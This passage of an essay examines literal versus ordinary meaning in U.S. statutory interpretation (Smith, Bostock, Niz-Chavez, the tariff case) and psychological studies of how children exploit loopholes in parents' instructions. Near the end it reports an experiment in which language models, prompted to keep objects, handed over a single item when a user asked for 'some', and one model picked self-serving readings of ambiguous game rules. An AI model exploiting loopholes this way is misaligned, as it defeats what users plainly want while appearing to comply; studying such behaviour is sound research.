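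In Notice & Comment's *Text and “Context”*, Adrian Vermeule, a constitutional law professor at Harvard, objects to the idea of context itself. Barrett counts some legal traditions as context, including the rule that a court may extend a filing deadline for someone whose opponent tricked them into missing it, but she treats the presumption that laws don't apply to past conduct as an outside value. Vermeule argues that both are old background principles that lawyers take for granted and that both promote values, so Barrett has no basis for categorizing them differently. He also asks whether the justices who dissented in these cases simply lacked common sense.

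Vermeule is right that one principle can be both context and a value. For example, a babysitter who knows that parents have authority over their children will use that principle to work out what a parent is likely to mean. But Barrett can still distinguish a hearer who uses the principle as evidence of what the speaker meant from a judge who uses it to limit the hearer's powers even when the speaker probably meant to grant them.

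### The justices return to the babysitter

This distinction mattered in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). A 1977 law lets the President "regulate . . . importation" in certain national emergencies, and President Trump relied on it to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. Six justices held that the law gave him no power to impose tariffs, and three dissented. As The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) explains, the six disagreed about why. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, and only Barrett and Justice Neil Gorsuch joined him in that. Kagan and two other justices thought ordinary interpretation was enough.

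All six in the majority relied on the words around "regulate". The law lists nine things the President may do, such as investigate, block and prohibit, and none of the other eight raises revenue. The government argued that a President who may prohibit imports may surely do something less extreme. The majority answered that a tariff is a different kind of power. A babysitter who may forbid television can presumably allow one program, but that doesn't mean she may charge the children a dollar to watch it.

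Gorsuch criticizes the babysitter example in his Supreme Court concurrence. Children do have fun on rollercoasters and in hotels, he writes, so the meaning of the parent's words can't explain why the trip was wrong. He thinks the trip violated a norm that someone with delegated authority needs clear permission to do anything extraordinary. If one parent leaves the children with the other, the same trip might well be fine. He also doubts that people would reach Barrett's answer in a kibbutz that raises its children communally, and says she has no evidence of what people expect when Congress delegates power.

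The first part of this argument is too hasty. "Stay in your room" also has a clear meaning, yet a reasonable child wouldn't think it applied if a bear appeared. Unstated limits often come from what speaker and hearer know about each other, not from doubt about a word's meaning. The other parent, a comparison Barrett also uses, is a poor test because that parent needs no permission and could take the children to the park whatever the sentence meant. A better test is the babysitter who has taken the children on such trips before. She has no authority of her own, yet the same words seem to allow her more, which suggests that context does affect what the parent conveys.

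Gorsuch has stronger evidence in old cases about people acting as agents for others. In 1827 an English court considered a document that let an agent act "generally" in another man's affairs. It held that the agent couldn't accept certain debts on the man's behalf, because courts read such documents strictly. In 1841 another English court held that the manager of a mine couldn't borrow money on the owner's credit, even in a sudden emergency. A reasonable manager might have thought the owner would want him to save the mine. If so, the court was protecting the owner from liability, not just working out what the owner had meant.

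Barrett replied that Gorsuch had attacked "a straw man", since she had never claimed that common sense alone explained all the cases. A reasonable reader also considers legal conventions and the Constitution, which gives lawmaking power to Congress. She thinks their only disagreement may be about how clear Congress has to be. As she understands him, Gorsuch would always require Congress to speak precisely when it gives away a major power, whereas she would accept less obvious clues. If the parent had only shown the babysitter the suitcases, Barrett might allow the trip, but a rule requiring express permission would forbid it even if the babysitter had understood the parent correctly.

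## “Uses a firearm” and “because of sex”: literal and ordinary meaning in court

The babysitter can phone the one parent she works for, but a judge can't ask a statute's author what it means. Hundreds of legislators voted for it, perhaps with different aims, and some may have died. Millions of people have to follow the same words, and few know how the bill became law. Statutes also last a long time, and in *The Meaning of Sex*, William Eskridge, Brian Slocum and Stefan Gries argue that long-lived ones inevitably develop beyond what the legislators who passed them expected.

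Some readers of a statute also have a motive to misread it. Kent wants to buy what Georgia wants him to buy, but an importer would prefer that a tax not apply to his goods. *Literalism in Statutory Interpretation* points out that people in conversation can usually count on each other to cooperate, while a legislature has to expect readers who look for loopholes. Legislatures therefore spell out more of what they mean, so the semantic content of their sentences is usually closer to what they assert. This is a reason to read statutes more literally than instructions for an errand, since a drafter who lists exceptions has probably thought about which ones to include. Readers still need context, because drafters use ordinary words with more than one sense.

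### Why textualists reject literalism

Antonin Scalia, the Supreme Court justice who did most to spread textualism, wrote that "the good textualist is not a literalist". Justice Brett Kavanaugh argues for following a statute's ordinary meaning instead, because people need to be able to find out what the law requires of them, and voters can hold legislators responsible for a law only if they can understand it. A literal reading can prevent both. Kavanaugh's example is a ban on vehicles in a park, which he thinks would literally cover a baby stroller, though a parent who read the ban would not realize that it applied to her.

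*Literalism in Statutory Interpretation* describes textualism as a view about what judges should do in hard cases. Textualists say judges should ask what a reasonable reader would most likely take the legislature to be asserting, even when this is unclear, rather than what the legislators privately intended or which reading would do the most good.

Textualists all accept that context matters, so when one accuses another of literalism, the charge is that the other left out some part of the context that would have changed a reasonable reader's understanding. Textualists now dominate the Supreme Court, so they often argue with one another about this. In *Textualism’s Defining Moment*, Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia identify twelve kinds of choice that regularly divide them. For example, a judge may work out a phrase's meaning from its separate words or consider the phrase as a whole, and may read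 a word broadly or narrowly.

### The gun and the cane

John Smith offered an undercover officer an automatic weapon in exchange for cocaine. Federal law imposed extra punishment on anyone who "uses" a firearm "during and in relation to" a drug trafficking crime, which for this kind of weapon was thirty years in prison. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court had to decide whether Smith had used the gun by offering to trade it.

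The Supreme Court ruled against Smith, six to three. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the majority that using a thing means employing it, and that Smith had employed his gun to get cocaine. She found support elsewhere in the same law, which let the government seize guns "used" in various crimes, including some that consist of selling or shipping guns. She also thought a gun in a drug deal was dangerous even if its owner meant to trade it, since he could instantly turn it on someone.

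Scalia dissented. He wrote that someone who asks "Do you use a cane?" wants to know whether you walk with one, not whether you have your grandfather's silver-handled walking stick on display in the hall. In the same way, he thought, using a firearm ordinarily means using it as a weapon.

The disagreement arises because "use" is *polysemous*, meaning it has several related senses. Polysemy differs from plain ambiguity, in which a word has unrelated meanings, as "bank" can mean a financial business or the side of a river. "Use" can mean employing a thing for any purpose or employing it for its usual purpose. A dictionary may list both senses, but it can't show which one Congress had in mind.

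*Literalism in Statutory Interpretation* explains how a reader might arrive at the narrower one. With its steps separated, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. A speaker mentions using a thing but doesn't say how.
2. If the use were unusual, hearers would normally want to know.
3. So a speaker who had an unusual use in mind would normally mention it.
4. This speaker added no such qualification.
5. So a reasonable hearer will take the speaker to mean the usual use.

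This reasoning works well for reports. A witness who told the police "Smith used a gun" without saying that he was trying to trade it would have misled them. But Congress was writing a rule for future events, and a drafter who wants to cover every use has a good reason not to list them. The missing qualification is therefore weaker evidence in a statute than in a witness's report.

Scalia's cane example avoids this difficulty because it is a question, and the person who asks it doesn't know how the cane is used either. We understand the question narrowly because we can guess why someone would ask it. A doctor asks it to find out how well a patient walks. If a theater's props manager asks an actor whether he uses a cane in the second act, she wants to hear about it even if he only twirls it. The right sense of "uses a firearm" likewise depends on why Congress wanted the extra punishment. Scalia's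 reading is better if Congress wanted to deter people from threatening or shooting each other during drug deals, and O'Connor's is better if it wanted to keep guns out of drug deals altogether.

The Court has chosen the narrower, everyday sense of a word in other cases. In 1931 it held that a law against transporting a stolen "motor vehicle" didn't cover an airplane, because in everyday speech a vehicle moves on land. In 2012 it held that payments to "interpreters" didn't include the cost of translating documents.

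In *Watson v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court limited even the broad sense of "use." Michael Watson gave drugs and received a gun, the reverse of Smith's trade, and the Court held that he had not used the gun. Justice David Souter compared him to a boy who trades an apple for a granola bar. People would say that the boy used the apple, but not that he used the granola bar. Punishing only the person who brings the gun makes little sense if Congress wanted to keep guns out of drug deals, but the result does match how people talk about trades.

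### Gorsuch's word-by-word argument

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids an employer to "discriminate against any individual" because of "such individual's" sex, race, color, religion or national origin. Three workers relied on it in the Supreme Court case *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020). Gerald Bostock, a child welfare advocate, and Donald Zarda, a skydiving instructor, alleged that their employers had fired them for being gay. Aimee Stephens, who had presented as a man when a funeral home hired her, lost her job after telling her employer that she would live and work as a woman.

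The Court ruled for the workers by six votes to three. Gorsuch wrote for the majority and examined the main terms one at a time, using their ordinary meaning in 1964. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. "Sex" refers to the biological difference between male and female. The employers wanted this narrow definition, and Gorsuch accepted it for the sake of argument.
2. An employer acts "because of" sex if sex is a *but-for cause*, meaning that the employer would have acted differently if the worker's sex had been different. An event can have several such causes. A crash may happen both because one driver ran a red light and because the other didn't signal a turn.
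3. To "discriminate against" people is to treat them worse than others in a similar situation.
4. Title VII protects each "individual", so an employer can't defend itself by showing that it treats men and women equally as groups.
5. So an employer violates Title VII if it intentionally fires someone partly because of that person's sex.
6. An employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, has done this.

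Gorsuch reasoned similarly about Stephens. If an employer fires a woman because she was identified as male at birth, and would have kept an otherwise identical woman identified as female at birth, then sex made the difference.

The argument doesn't rely on a modern definition of sex or on anyone's view of homosexuality, and it fits earlier decisions. In 1971 the Court ruled against a company that refused to hire mothers of young children but hired fathers, even though the company hired many other women. In 1978 the Court ruled against an employer that made women pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average. That policy treated the sexes evenly as groups, but an individual woman might pay more and still die as early as a man.

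The employers objected that Gorsuch had made the wrong comparison. If we imagine Bostock as a woman who is still attracted to men, we change his sexual orientation as well as his sex. They thought we should compare him with a woman attracted to women, whom the county would also have fired. Gorsuch answered with the example of an employer who hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. This employer could defend rejecting a woman who wants to be a mechanic by comparing her with a man who wants to be a secretary, since both defy traditional roles and he would reject both. But her sex would still clearly be part of the reason he rejected her.

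Mitchell Berman and Guha Krishnamurthi argue in *Bostock Was Bogus* (2021) that the test went wrong because Gorsuch broke basic rules for reasoning about what would have happened in different circumstances. *Dimensional Disparate Treatment* defends the decision on textualist grounds, but only for an ordinary reader who takes account of how legislatures typically communicate. The but-for test gives an answer only once we decide which facts about Bostock to hold constant, and we can't decide that from the dictionary definition of "because of".

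### Kavanaugh's charge of literalism

Kavanaugh assumed for the sake of argument that firing someone for being gay may "as a very literal matter" involve a distinction based on sex. He said this was not enough, because courts follow ordinary meaning and a phrase can mean less than its separate words suggest. For example, people use "three-pointer" for a long shot in basketball, though it could literally be a field goal in football, and "washing machine" for a machine that washes clothes, though it could literally be a machine for washing anything.

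*Literalism in Statutory Interpretation* finds such examples unhelpful because "washing machine" is a compound with its own dictionary entry, while "discriminate because of sex" is an ordinary phrase. Kavanaugh had a better example, in which an employer must fire two of four workers: a straight man, a straight woman, a gay man and a lesbian. An employer hostile to women will fire the two women, while one hostile to gay people will fire the gay man and the lesbian. Kavanaugh thought that treating the second employer's bias as a form of the first employer's ignored how people talk and think.

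He also argued that few people, in 1964 or since, would say that Bostock lost his job because he was a man. Federal laws that prohibit discrimination based on sexual orientation list it separately from sex, and members of Congress had introduced bills since the 1970s to add it to the law on employment. The first ten federal appeals courts to consider whether Title VII covered such discrimination, with some thirty judges, had all decided that it didn't.

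Gorsuch accepted that Bostock would probably tell a friend he had been fired for being gay. But he said that people in conversation give the cause that will best inform the listener, and that listing every but-for cause would be tiresome. The woman in the 1971 case would have told her friends that the company turned her down for being a mother, not for being a woman, and she still won. As for the separate laws, Gorsuch denied that a specific case falls outside a general rule just because Congress didn't mention it, since Title VII also covers sexual harassment and discrimination against mothers without mentioning either.

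This answer uses Grice's account of conversation well. The reason someone gives when asked "Why did they fire you?" is poor evidence of everything she would accept as a cause. But the answer doesn't fully address Kavanaugh's view that the whole phrase has a narrower meaning in ordinary use, just as "use a cane" does.

### Two senses of "discriminate"

Neither dissent gave its own interpretation of Title VII. *Literalism in Statutory Interpretation* suspects that this was strategic, because any interpretation that supported the dissenters would have been hard to reconcile with the Court's earlier decisions. The paper therefore constructs one for Kavanaugh, using two senses of "discriminate". In the broad sense, an employer discriminates by treating someone worse than others, while in the narrow sense the treatment must also disadvantage one social group relative to another. Under the narrow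 sense, Title VII would prohibit actions that disadvantage either sex relative to the other, whether or not the employer intended this.

| What the employer does | Broad sense | Narrow sense |
|---|---|---|
| Hires fathers of young children but not mothers | discrimination | discrimination |
| Fires a woman for being unfeminine and a man for being unmasculine | discrimination | not obviously |
| Fires gay men and lesbians alike | discrimination | not obviously |
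| Fires anyone who is often late, which affects both sexes equally | no discrimination | no discrimination |

The narrow sense doesn't clearly exclude Bostock's claim. Eskridge has argued that treating gay people badly helps preserve traditional gender roles, and so disadvantages women relative to men.

A reader in 1964 might have had reason to choose the narrow sense. Justice Samuel Alito, in the other dissent, reviewed earlier laws against sex discrimination and concluded that people saw them as part of the long campaign for women's equality. A reader who knew this might have thought Congress was writing about the relative position of the two sexes.

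Gorsuch briefly considered a reading based on groups and rejected it because Title VII refers repeatedly to an "individual". *Literalism in Statutory Interpretation* argues that this repeats the mistake of reading a word by itself. The law lets individuals sue, so it naturally refers to them, and an individual can complain that an employer treated her worse as part of keeping women down.

That is a fair criticism, but Gorsuch had more than the word "individual" to support him. The pension decision had already rejected the defense that a policy was fair to men and women as groups. The workers' lawyers could also compare their clients to people whose employer fires anyone married to a person of another race. Such an employer treats the races alike as groups, but few people would hesitate to say it discriminates because of race.

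Berman and Krishnamurthi object to the use of precedent because a court's earlier decision needn't reflect what the words ordinarily meant in 1964. They reject the majority's textualist argument about sexual orientation, although they think the Court's conclusion about gender identity was defensible. They also think the Court probably reached the correct legal result on sexual orientation, and that this counts against textualism. They argue that judges should consider several kinds of reasons when interpreting a statute.

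### When nobody expected the result

The employers also argued that few people in 1964 would have expected Title VII to protect gay or transgender workers. Gorsuch replied that broad rules often apply in ways their drafters didn't foresee. In 1998 the Court had applied Title VII to a man whose male co-workers sexually harassed him, though such harassment wasn't Congress's main concern when it passed the law. In the 1960s, the agency that enforces Title VII thought employers could advertise men's and women's jobs separately, and some courts later held that an employer could fire a woman for refusing his advances. Gorsuch also asked whose expectations should count, since gay and transgender workers began filing complaints under Title VII within about a decade of its passage.

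People can misjudge what their own instructions cover. Suppose a father tells a babysitter to give his allergic son nothing with nuts in it. If she asked him about marzipan, he might say it was fine because he didn't know it contains almonds. His instruction would still rule it out, and he would admit his mistake once he read the label.

This complicates the test of asking the speaker beforehand. A restaurant owner who says her ban on dogs doesn't include guide dogs is explaining what she meant, while the father who approves marzipan is making a mistake about almonds. Most members of Congress in 1964 would probably have said that Title VII didn't cover firing a man for being gay. Gorsuch would compare them to the father. But they knew what homosexuality was, and many might have listened to his whole argument and still said that this wasn't what they meant by sex discrimination, which would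 make them more like the restaurant owner.

Kavanaugh could accept everything Gorsuch said about legislators' expectations. In his view, the majority confused those expectations with the ordinary meaning of "because of sex." When men harass a man because he is male, people would readily call it discrimination because of sex, even if nobody in Congress had thought of it. Kavanaugh denied that people would say the same when an employer fires a man for being gay.

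Andrew Koppelman (2020) thinks such arguments, which he calls "subtractive moves", take people out of a statute without relying on anything in its language. According to Berman and Krishnamurthi, he distinguishes a word's typical examples from everything that falls under its definition. "Bird" usually brings to mind an animal that flies, but penguins are birds too. On this view, Alito considered only typical cases of sex discrimination, and discrimination against gay workers is an atypical case, like the penguin. Berman and Krishnamurthi answer that the comparison would work if Congress banned age discrimination to protect the old and an employer then fired someone for being too young, since youth is plainly a matter of age. They don't think sexual orientation is a matter of "such individual's sex" in that way, whether we consider typical cases or the full definition.

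### The notice in two parts

Kavanaugh accused Gorsuch of literalism again in *Niz-Chavez v. Garland* (2021). Some immigrants whom the government wants to deport can ask to stay if they have lived in the United States continuously for ten years. Time stops counting toward the ten years when the government serves "a notice to appear", which must include the time and date of the hearing. The government had sent Agusto Niz-Chavez the required information in two documents. Gorsuch, again writing for the majority, held that "a" notice meant a single document. Kavanaugh replied that "a" doesn't always mean a single document, since a person can send "a job application" in several parts.

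*Literalism in Statutory Interpretation* argues that both focused on the wrong word. "A" means the same thing on either reading, but "notice" can refer to a piece of paper or to the information it conveys, and only the piece of paper has to arrive all at once. Gorsuch did give some evidence for the paper sense by pointing out that nobody thinks prosecutors may deliver "an indictment" in fragments. He was therefore less open to the charge of literalism than in *Bostock*.

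The essay's main objection is that literalism hides choices like this one. A judge who defines each word and combines the definitions appears to have no discretion, but if a word has two senses, she has already chosen one, perhaps without giving a reason. The legal scholar Tara Leigh Grove has defended Gorsuch's style of textualism because it limits judges' discretion, and the essay replies that it only hides that discretion. Grove's view is more plausible where a word has one obvious sense. A judge who may consider Title VII's whole social background has more to choose from than one who must keep to its text, but her choices are also easier to see and criticize.

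### How ordinary readers apply the words

Alito wrote that a survey of every American in 1964 would have supported the dissenters. Before the Court ruled, the law professor James Macleod tried something similar with a nationally representative sample of Americans. *Finding Original Public Meaning* (Macleod, 2021) reports four studies in which people applied Title VII's wording to cases involving sexual orientation, transgender workers and workers who didn't conform to gender stereotypes. One study reversed the moral character of the case to test whether people were looking for a way to blame an employer they disapproved of.

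An earlier draft by Macleod, *Because of Sex*, reports that most participants said an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender also fires that person "because of" sex, even when "sex" had its narrow 1964 definition. The result was stronger for wording that Congress added in 1991, which makes an employer liable if sex was a "motivating factor". Participants found discrimination against gay workers at least as clearly covered as discrimination against workers who defied gender stereotypes, which courts already considered unlawful. Macleod concludes that the majority was probably right about how ordinary readers in 1964 would have understood Title VII.

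The studies are good evidence against Kavanaugh's claim that the ordinary meaning plainly supported his position. They are weaker evidence about 1964, because giving participants an old definition of "sex" doesn't give them the beliefs of people who lived then. The form of the question also matters, because someone who wouldn't think of saying that Bostock lost his job because of his sex may still agree when a researcher asks whether he did. Macleod recognizes this, and argues that textualists disagree partly because they imagine asking readers different questions and giving them different background information.

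Tobia and Mikhail's *Two Types of Empirical Textualism* (2021) explains the disagreement in *Bostock* differently. They think Alito and Kavanaugh equated ordinary meaning with how ordinary people understand a statute, while Gorsuch combined common understanding with the meaning courts had already given to terms such as "because of". Their experiment on public judgments about the phrase illustrates the difference. They welcome surveys but doubt that surveys will produce uncontroversial answers. Grove's *Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"* (2022) goes further and disputes that ordinary meaning is mainly an empirical question. If a reasonable reader is partly a legal ideal, as Squitieri argued about the babysitter survey, most survey participants can be wrong about what that reader would conclude.

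In *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside* (2022), Kevin Tobia, Brian Slocum and Victoria Nourse gave 4,500 Americans hypothetical legal rules and asked how the rules applied. Participants often didn't read the rules literally, a tendency Tobia, Slocum and Nourse call "intuitive anti-literalism". For example, they tended to understand words such as "any" as limited by context, much as a teacher's "everyone" means everyone in the class. This finding supports Kavanaugh's general principle that ordinary readers don't read literally, even though Macleod's participants mostly rejected his conclusion about Title VII.

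Some judges have also asked language models about ordinary meaning. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline could count as "landscaping", and it answered yes. Later that year he asked three models what "physically restrained" means, ten times each, and found that the answers varied in detail but broadly agreed. Repeating a question doesn't show whether rewording it would change the answers. Jonathan Choi, in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), found that models' answers depended heavily on how he phrased the question, and warned that judges could pick the answers they liked. *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), by Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues, reports that changing a question's format could greatly change a model's conclusion, and that models' answers matched people's judgments only weakly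 to moderately. Newer models may be more consistent, but a judge would still have to choose between asking why Bostock lost his job and asking whether he lost it because of his sex.

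## Loopholes: following the words in order to avoid the instruction

A girl is playing in her room with toys all over the floor. Her mother comes in and says, "When I come back, I don't want to see anything on the floor." The girl would rather not put the toys away, but she doesn't want to get into trouble. When her mother returns, the toys are in a heap on the bed.

*Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, by the psychologists Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), begins with an example of a girl and her mother. Unlike Kent and Cheryl, who wanted to do what they had been told but had trouble working out what it was, the girl knows what her mother wants but would prefer something else. She looks for a reading of the words that lets her have it, and finds a loophole, which is an act that fits the words of an instruction but defeats what the actor knows the speaker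 meant.

The same heap of toys needn't be a loophole. If the girl had thought her mother was worried about someone tripping, she would have misunderstood the instruction. If her mother had been worried about that, the girl would have done exactly what she asked. The heap is a loophole only because the girl knows what her mother meant, and nobody can tell what she knows by looking at the bed.

Children have other ways to resist without openly refusing. In *Flirting with resistance*, a study of how children describe resisting their parents, a thirteen-year-old girl says of her father's request to do a chore, "I pretended I didn't hear him." The wording of the request doesn't matter to her excuse, because she pretends she never heard it, whereas a child who uses a loophole admits hearing the instruction and claims to have followed it.

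The girl doesn't usually read the whole sentence literally, however. On a literal reading, her mother is only reporting a wish, and "anything on the floor" includes the rug, the bed and the girl herself. The girl treats the sentence as an order and takes "anything" to mean toys, as her mother intended. She abandons the ordinary meaning only where it would require something she'd rather not do.

### When children begin

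Bridgers and colleagues asked 260 American parents about 425 children aged three to eighteen. After reading a definition of loopholes, the parents classified two stories, and 93% recognized the loophole. They then reported that 45% of the children currently used loopholes and that another 15% had used them in the past. One child, told "You need to do some reading," read one sentence. Another, told to stop jumping on a couch, moved to a different couch.

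On average, parents said that their children began using loopholes at 5.6 years, did so most often at 7.4 and tapered off at 9.3. Some parents said it began at age two, but the researchers think those children had probably misunderstood the instruction. The average age for tapering off may be too low, since it can include only the 62 children who had already stopped and not older children who still use loopholes.

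Older research helps explain why loopholes appear at about this age. Olson (1978), in *Assent and Compliance in Children's Language Comprehension*, distinguished two ways of responding to a remark. A child who hears "Can you turn over the cup?" can *assent* by saying yes, or *comply* by turning it over. His colleague Beverly Wolfus tried such sentences on kindergartners, aged about five, and second graders, aged about seven. All of them obeyed direct commands such as "Put the top on the pen," but they differed over sentences that could be either questions or requests.

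| What the adult said | Kindergarten: only assented | Grade 2: only assented |
|---|---|---|
| "Can you turn over the cup?" | 8% | 64% |
| "Tell me if you can…" | 8% | 69% |
| "Do you know how to…?" | 25% | 91% |
| "Do you know what this is?" | 5% | 30% |

The second graders may not have been exploiting a loophole. Adults at school do ask children what they can do, so a seven-year-old who says "Yes" may be waiting to hear what comes next. But another of Olson's experiments suggests that children of this age can distinguish a speaker's words from the speaker's intention. In one story, Kevin looks at his sister's share of the popcorn and says, "You've got more than me." When the experimenter asked what Kevin had said, four- and five-year-olds often answered with a request, such as "Can I have some?" Seven- and eight-year-olds tended to repeat his words and, when asked why he had said them,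 explained that he wanted more.

A child has to be able to separate an instruction's words from its intention before she can use the words to avoid the intention. Olson concluded that children begin by asking what the speaker wants done, and only gradually learn to consider the words by themselves. This makes it harder to argue that literal meaning is the natural starting point and everything else is an addition. It doesn't refute strict literalism, which is a view about what instructions mean and not about how children learn to understand them.

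### How much trouble a loophole causes

Bridgers and colleagues suspected that children use loopholes because they expect to get in less trouble than if they refused. They turned parents' anecdotes into nine stories, each with three possible endings. In one story, a parent says "Put down the tablet," and the child obeys, ignores the order, or puts the tablet down but keeps looking at it. Fifty-five adults rated the endings on scales from 0 to 3. They expected a loophole to cause about 0.65 points less trouble than refusal, and thought the parent would find it funnier than either refusal or obedience.

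In a pilot study, twenty children aged four to ten heard some of the same stories and chose among four faces to show how much trouble the child would be in. They too expected less trouble for loopholes than for refusal. The gap was 0.6 points among the younger half of the children and 1.2 among the older half, though with so few children this difference could be due to chance. One child said of a loophole, "It is doing what her mom said but not exactly what her mom meant."

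*Learning Loopholes*, the group's larger project, involved 733 participants in four studies. It again found that children, here aged four to ten, expect less trouble for using a loophole than for refusing. Another of the studies found that children aged five to ten got better with age at coming up with loopholes themselves.

Using a loophole doesn't always reduce the trouble a person gets into. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) gave 360 adults stories in which one adult tells another to do something. Half read neutral stories. In one, Omar's housemate says, "no bouncing balls in the kitchen," and Omar bounces his ball in the living room. The other half read stories involving a moral wrong. In one, Finn steals a package from a neighbor's porch, a friend says, "Put that package back," and Finn puts it back and takes a different one. Participants rated each response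 from 0 to 10.

| Rating of the loophole | Neutral stories | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble, compared with complying | 4.3 higher | 5.1 higher |
| Trouble, compared with refusing | 1.1 lower | no clear difference |
| How upset the speaker would be, compared with refusing | 1.3 lower | no clear difference |
| How funny the speaker would find it, compared with refusing | 1.1 higher | no clear difference |

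Parece and colleagues also wondered whether a loophole might sometimes be worse than refusal. In their imagined example, a man tells his wife to stop seeing Bill, and she then leaves Bill and starts an affair with Ted. When another 150 people compared loopholes and refusals directly, they didn't judge loopholes to be worse, even in the moral stories.

### Choosing a reading that one can defend

Bridgers and colleagues sketch a model of how someone arrives at a loophole. It extends the *Rational Speech Acts* framework, a mathematical version of Grice's idea that hearers work out what a speaker means by asking why she would choose those words. In their version, what the hearer works out is the speaker's goal. The process goes roughly like this:

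1. The hearer considers the possible readings of the instruction and how likely the speaker is to have meant each one.
2. She predicts what would happen if she acted on the likeliest reading.
3. If she can accept that result, she complies.
4. If she can't, she goes back to the other readings and weighs them by how useful they would be to her as well as by how likely they are.
5. She supposes that the speaker meant one of the useful readings, and plans what to do as if that were true.

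The girl needs a reading that her mother could believe. If she claimed to think that "anything on the floor" meant only socks, her mother wouldn't believe her. But she has what the researchers call *plausible deniability* about the toys on the bed, because a child might really have thought that only the floor mattered. *Communication and deniability*, a study of people who deny having meant what they seemed to say, points out that speakers can always claim to know their own past intentions best. The girl can similarly claim to know best how she understood the instruction.

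Some invented numbers show how deniability affects her choice. Suppose keeping the toys out is worth 4 to her and refusing would bring trouble worth 10, so she would rather comply than refuse. If her mother accepts the heap as a misunderstanding with probability *d*, and otherwise treats it as a refusal, the expected trouble is 10(1 − *d*). The loophole is better than complying only if 4 is greater than 10(1 − *d*), that is, if *d* is above 0.6.

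This may be one reason loopholes become rarer as children grow up. A mother may believe that a six-year-old misunderstood her, but is less likely to believe it of a twelve-year-old. Bridgers and colleagues suggest this explanation and add that the joke also becomes less funny.

The arithmetic leaves out the effort of finding a loophole. A person who can refuse without much consequence has little reason to search for a clever reading. So loopholes should be most attractive when the hearer's goals conflict with the speaker's and open refusal would bring serious consequences. In *Learning Loopholes*, children aged five to ten predicted that other children would be more likely to use loopholes when goals conflicted.

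Power affects the consequences of refusing. In a later study, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) wrote 36 stories in which the speaker has more power than the hearer, less, or the same amount. In one, somebody asks a worker to put "some paper" in the printer, and the worker can fill it, add a single sheet or refuse. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) reports that the study found people's likelihood of using a loophole depends on who has the power. Choi and colleagues suggest that a worker may not risk a loophole with her boss and may simply refuse a subordinate, so she is most likely to use one with an equal.

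Choi and colleagues gave the same stories to language models, along with new tests. In one test, they told a model to comply with a user's request while keeping as many gold rings or other objects as it could. The user then asked for "some". Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash often did the same. When the researchers separately asked these models what the user wanted, they always answered more than one, so they hadn't just misread the request. In a card game with an ambiguous scoring rule, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to choose whichever reading earned it more points, though not consistently.

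Power did not consistently affect the models' choices in the 36 stories. The models that exploited the word "some" did so regardless of how many objects they had or what the objects were worth, while a person might give away paper clips more freely than sports cars. The researchers' instructions created the conflict of goals, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would look for loopholes without such a prompt. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

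### A second meaning that both sides recognize

If the mother's instruction meant only what its words say, the girl with the heap on her bed would have obeyed it. She would have no reason to expect trouble, and what she did would not be clever or funny. But the adults who rated the neutral stories expected much more trouble for a loophole than for compliance, about four fifths of the way from compliance to refusal. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, likewise found that people can be seen as culpable without technically breaking the letter of a law.

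The girl's excuse also depends on a second meaning. "I thought you only meant the floor" is an excuse for misunderstanding, so it makes sense only if her mother meant something else. The girl knows what that was, because she is trying to avoid it. A loophole therefore works only when both of them recognize a meaning other than the one the girl claims to have followed.

A strict literalist can accept all this and say that the second meaning belongs to the mother, not to her instruction. On this view, the girl did what the instruction required and is in trouble for ignoring what her mother wanted. But suppose her mother had promised her an extra bedtime story for doing as she was told. The girl points to the bare floor and asks for the story. Her mother may laugh and read it, but most people would probably not say that she owed it to the girl. She would have owed it if the girl had really done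 as she was told.

The mother in this example meant what any reasonable child would have understood, so the example doesn't show whether the instruction has its speaker's meaning or its ordinary meaning. The two can differ even when someone uses a loophole. If the mother only wanted to vacuum and didn't care where the toys went, the girl did what her mother wanted while believing she was getting away with something.

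### Whether lighter blame gives the words authority

A defender of literal meaning can point out that people expect a loophole to cause less trouble than refusal. If the instruction simply meant that the toys should be put away, the girl who heaped them on her bed disobeyed it as much as if she had left them on the floor. Yet keeping to the words seems to have earned her some leniency, which suggests that the words have some authority even when everyone knows the speaker meant something else.

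The leniency may have other causes. Readers of the stories may not be sure that the child understood the instruction. In one story, a child who has to stop playing on an Xbox picks up a PlayStation, and a nine-year-old participant thought he might not be in trouble "because he might have been confused". Parents may also go easier on a child who makes them laugh. A loophole also often gives the speaker part of what he wanted. Omar's housemate still has to listen to the ball, but it isn't near the dishes.

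The moral stories seem to suggest that following the literal words matters little, since Finn gains little or nothing by returning the first package. But stealing is wrong whether or not a friend objects, so following the friend's words could never excuse the second theft. Bridgers and colleagues make a similar point with a child who is told to stop hitting his sister and starts kicking her, which may get him into more trouble than if he had kept hitting her. Omar has done nothing wrong apart from ignoring his housemate, so it matters more whether he did what his housemate literally said. Following the literal words may therefore partly excuse an act only when the act is wrong solely because someone gave an instruction.

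A better test would remove the doubt about what the child understood. Suppose the girl tells her brother, "She wants them in the toy box," and their mother overhears. Bridgers and colleagues expect people to be less generous when both sides know the hearer understood. If people then blamed the girl as much as a child who refused, the earlier leniency was probably due to doubt. If they still blamed her less, that would be stronger evidence that the words have some authority of their own.

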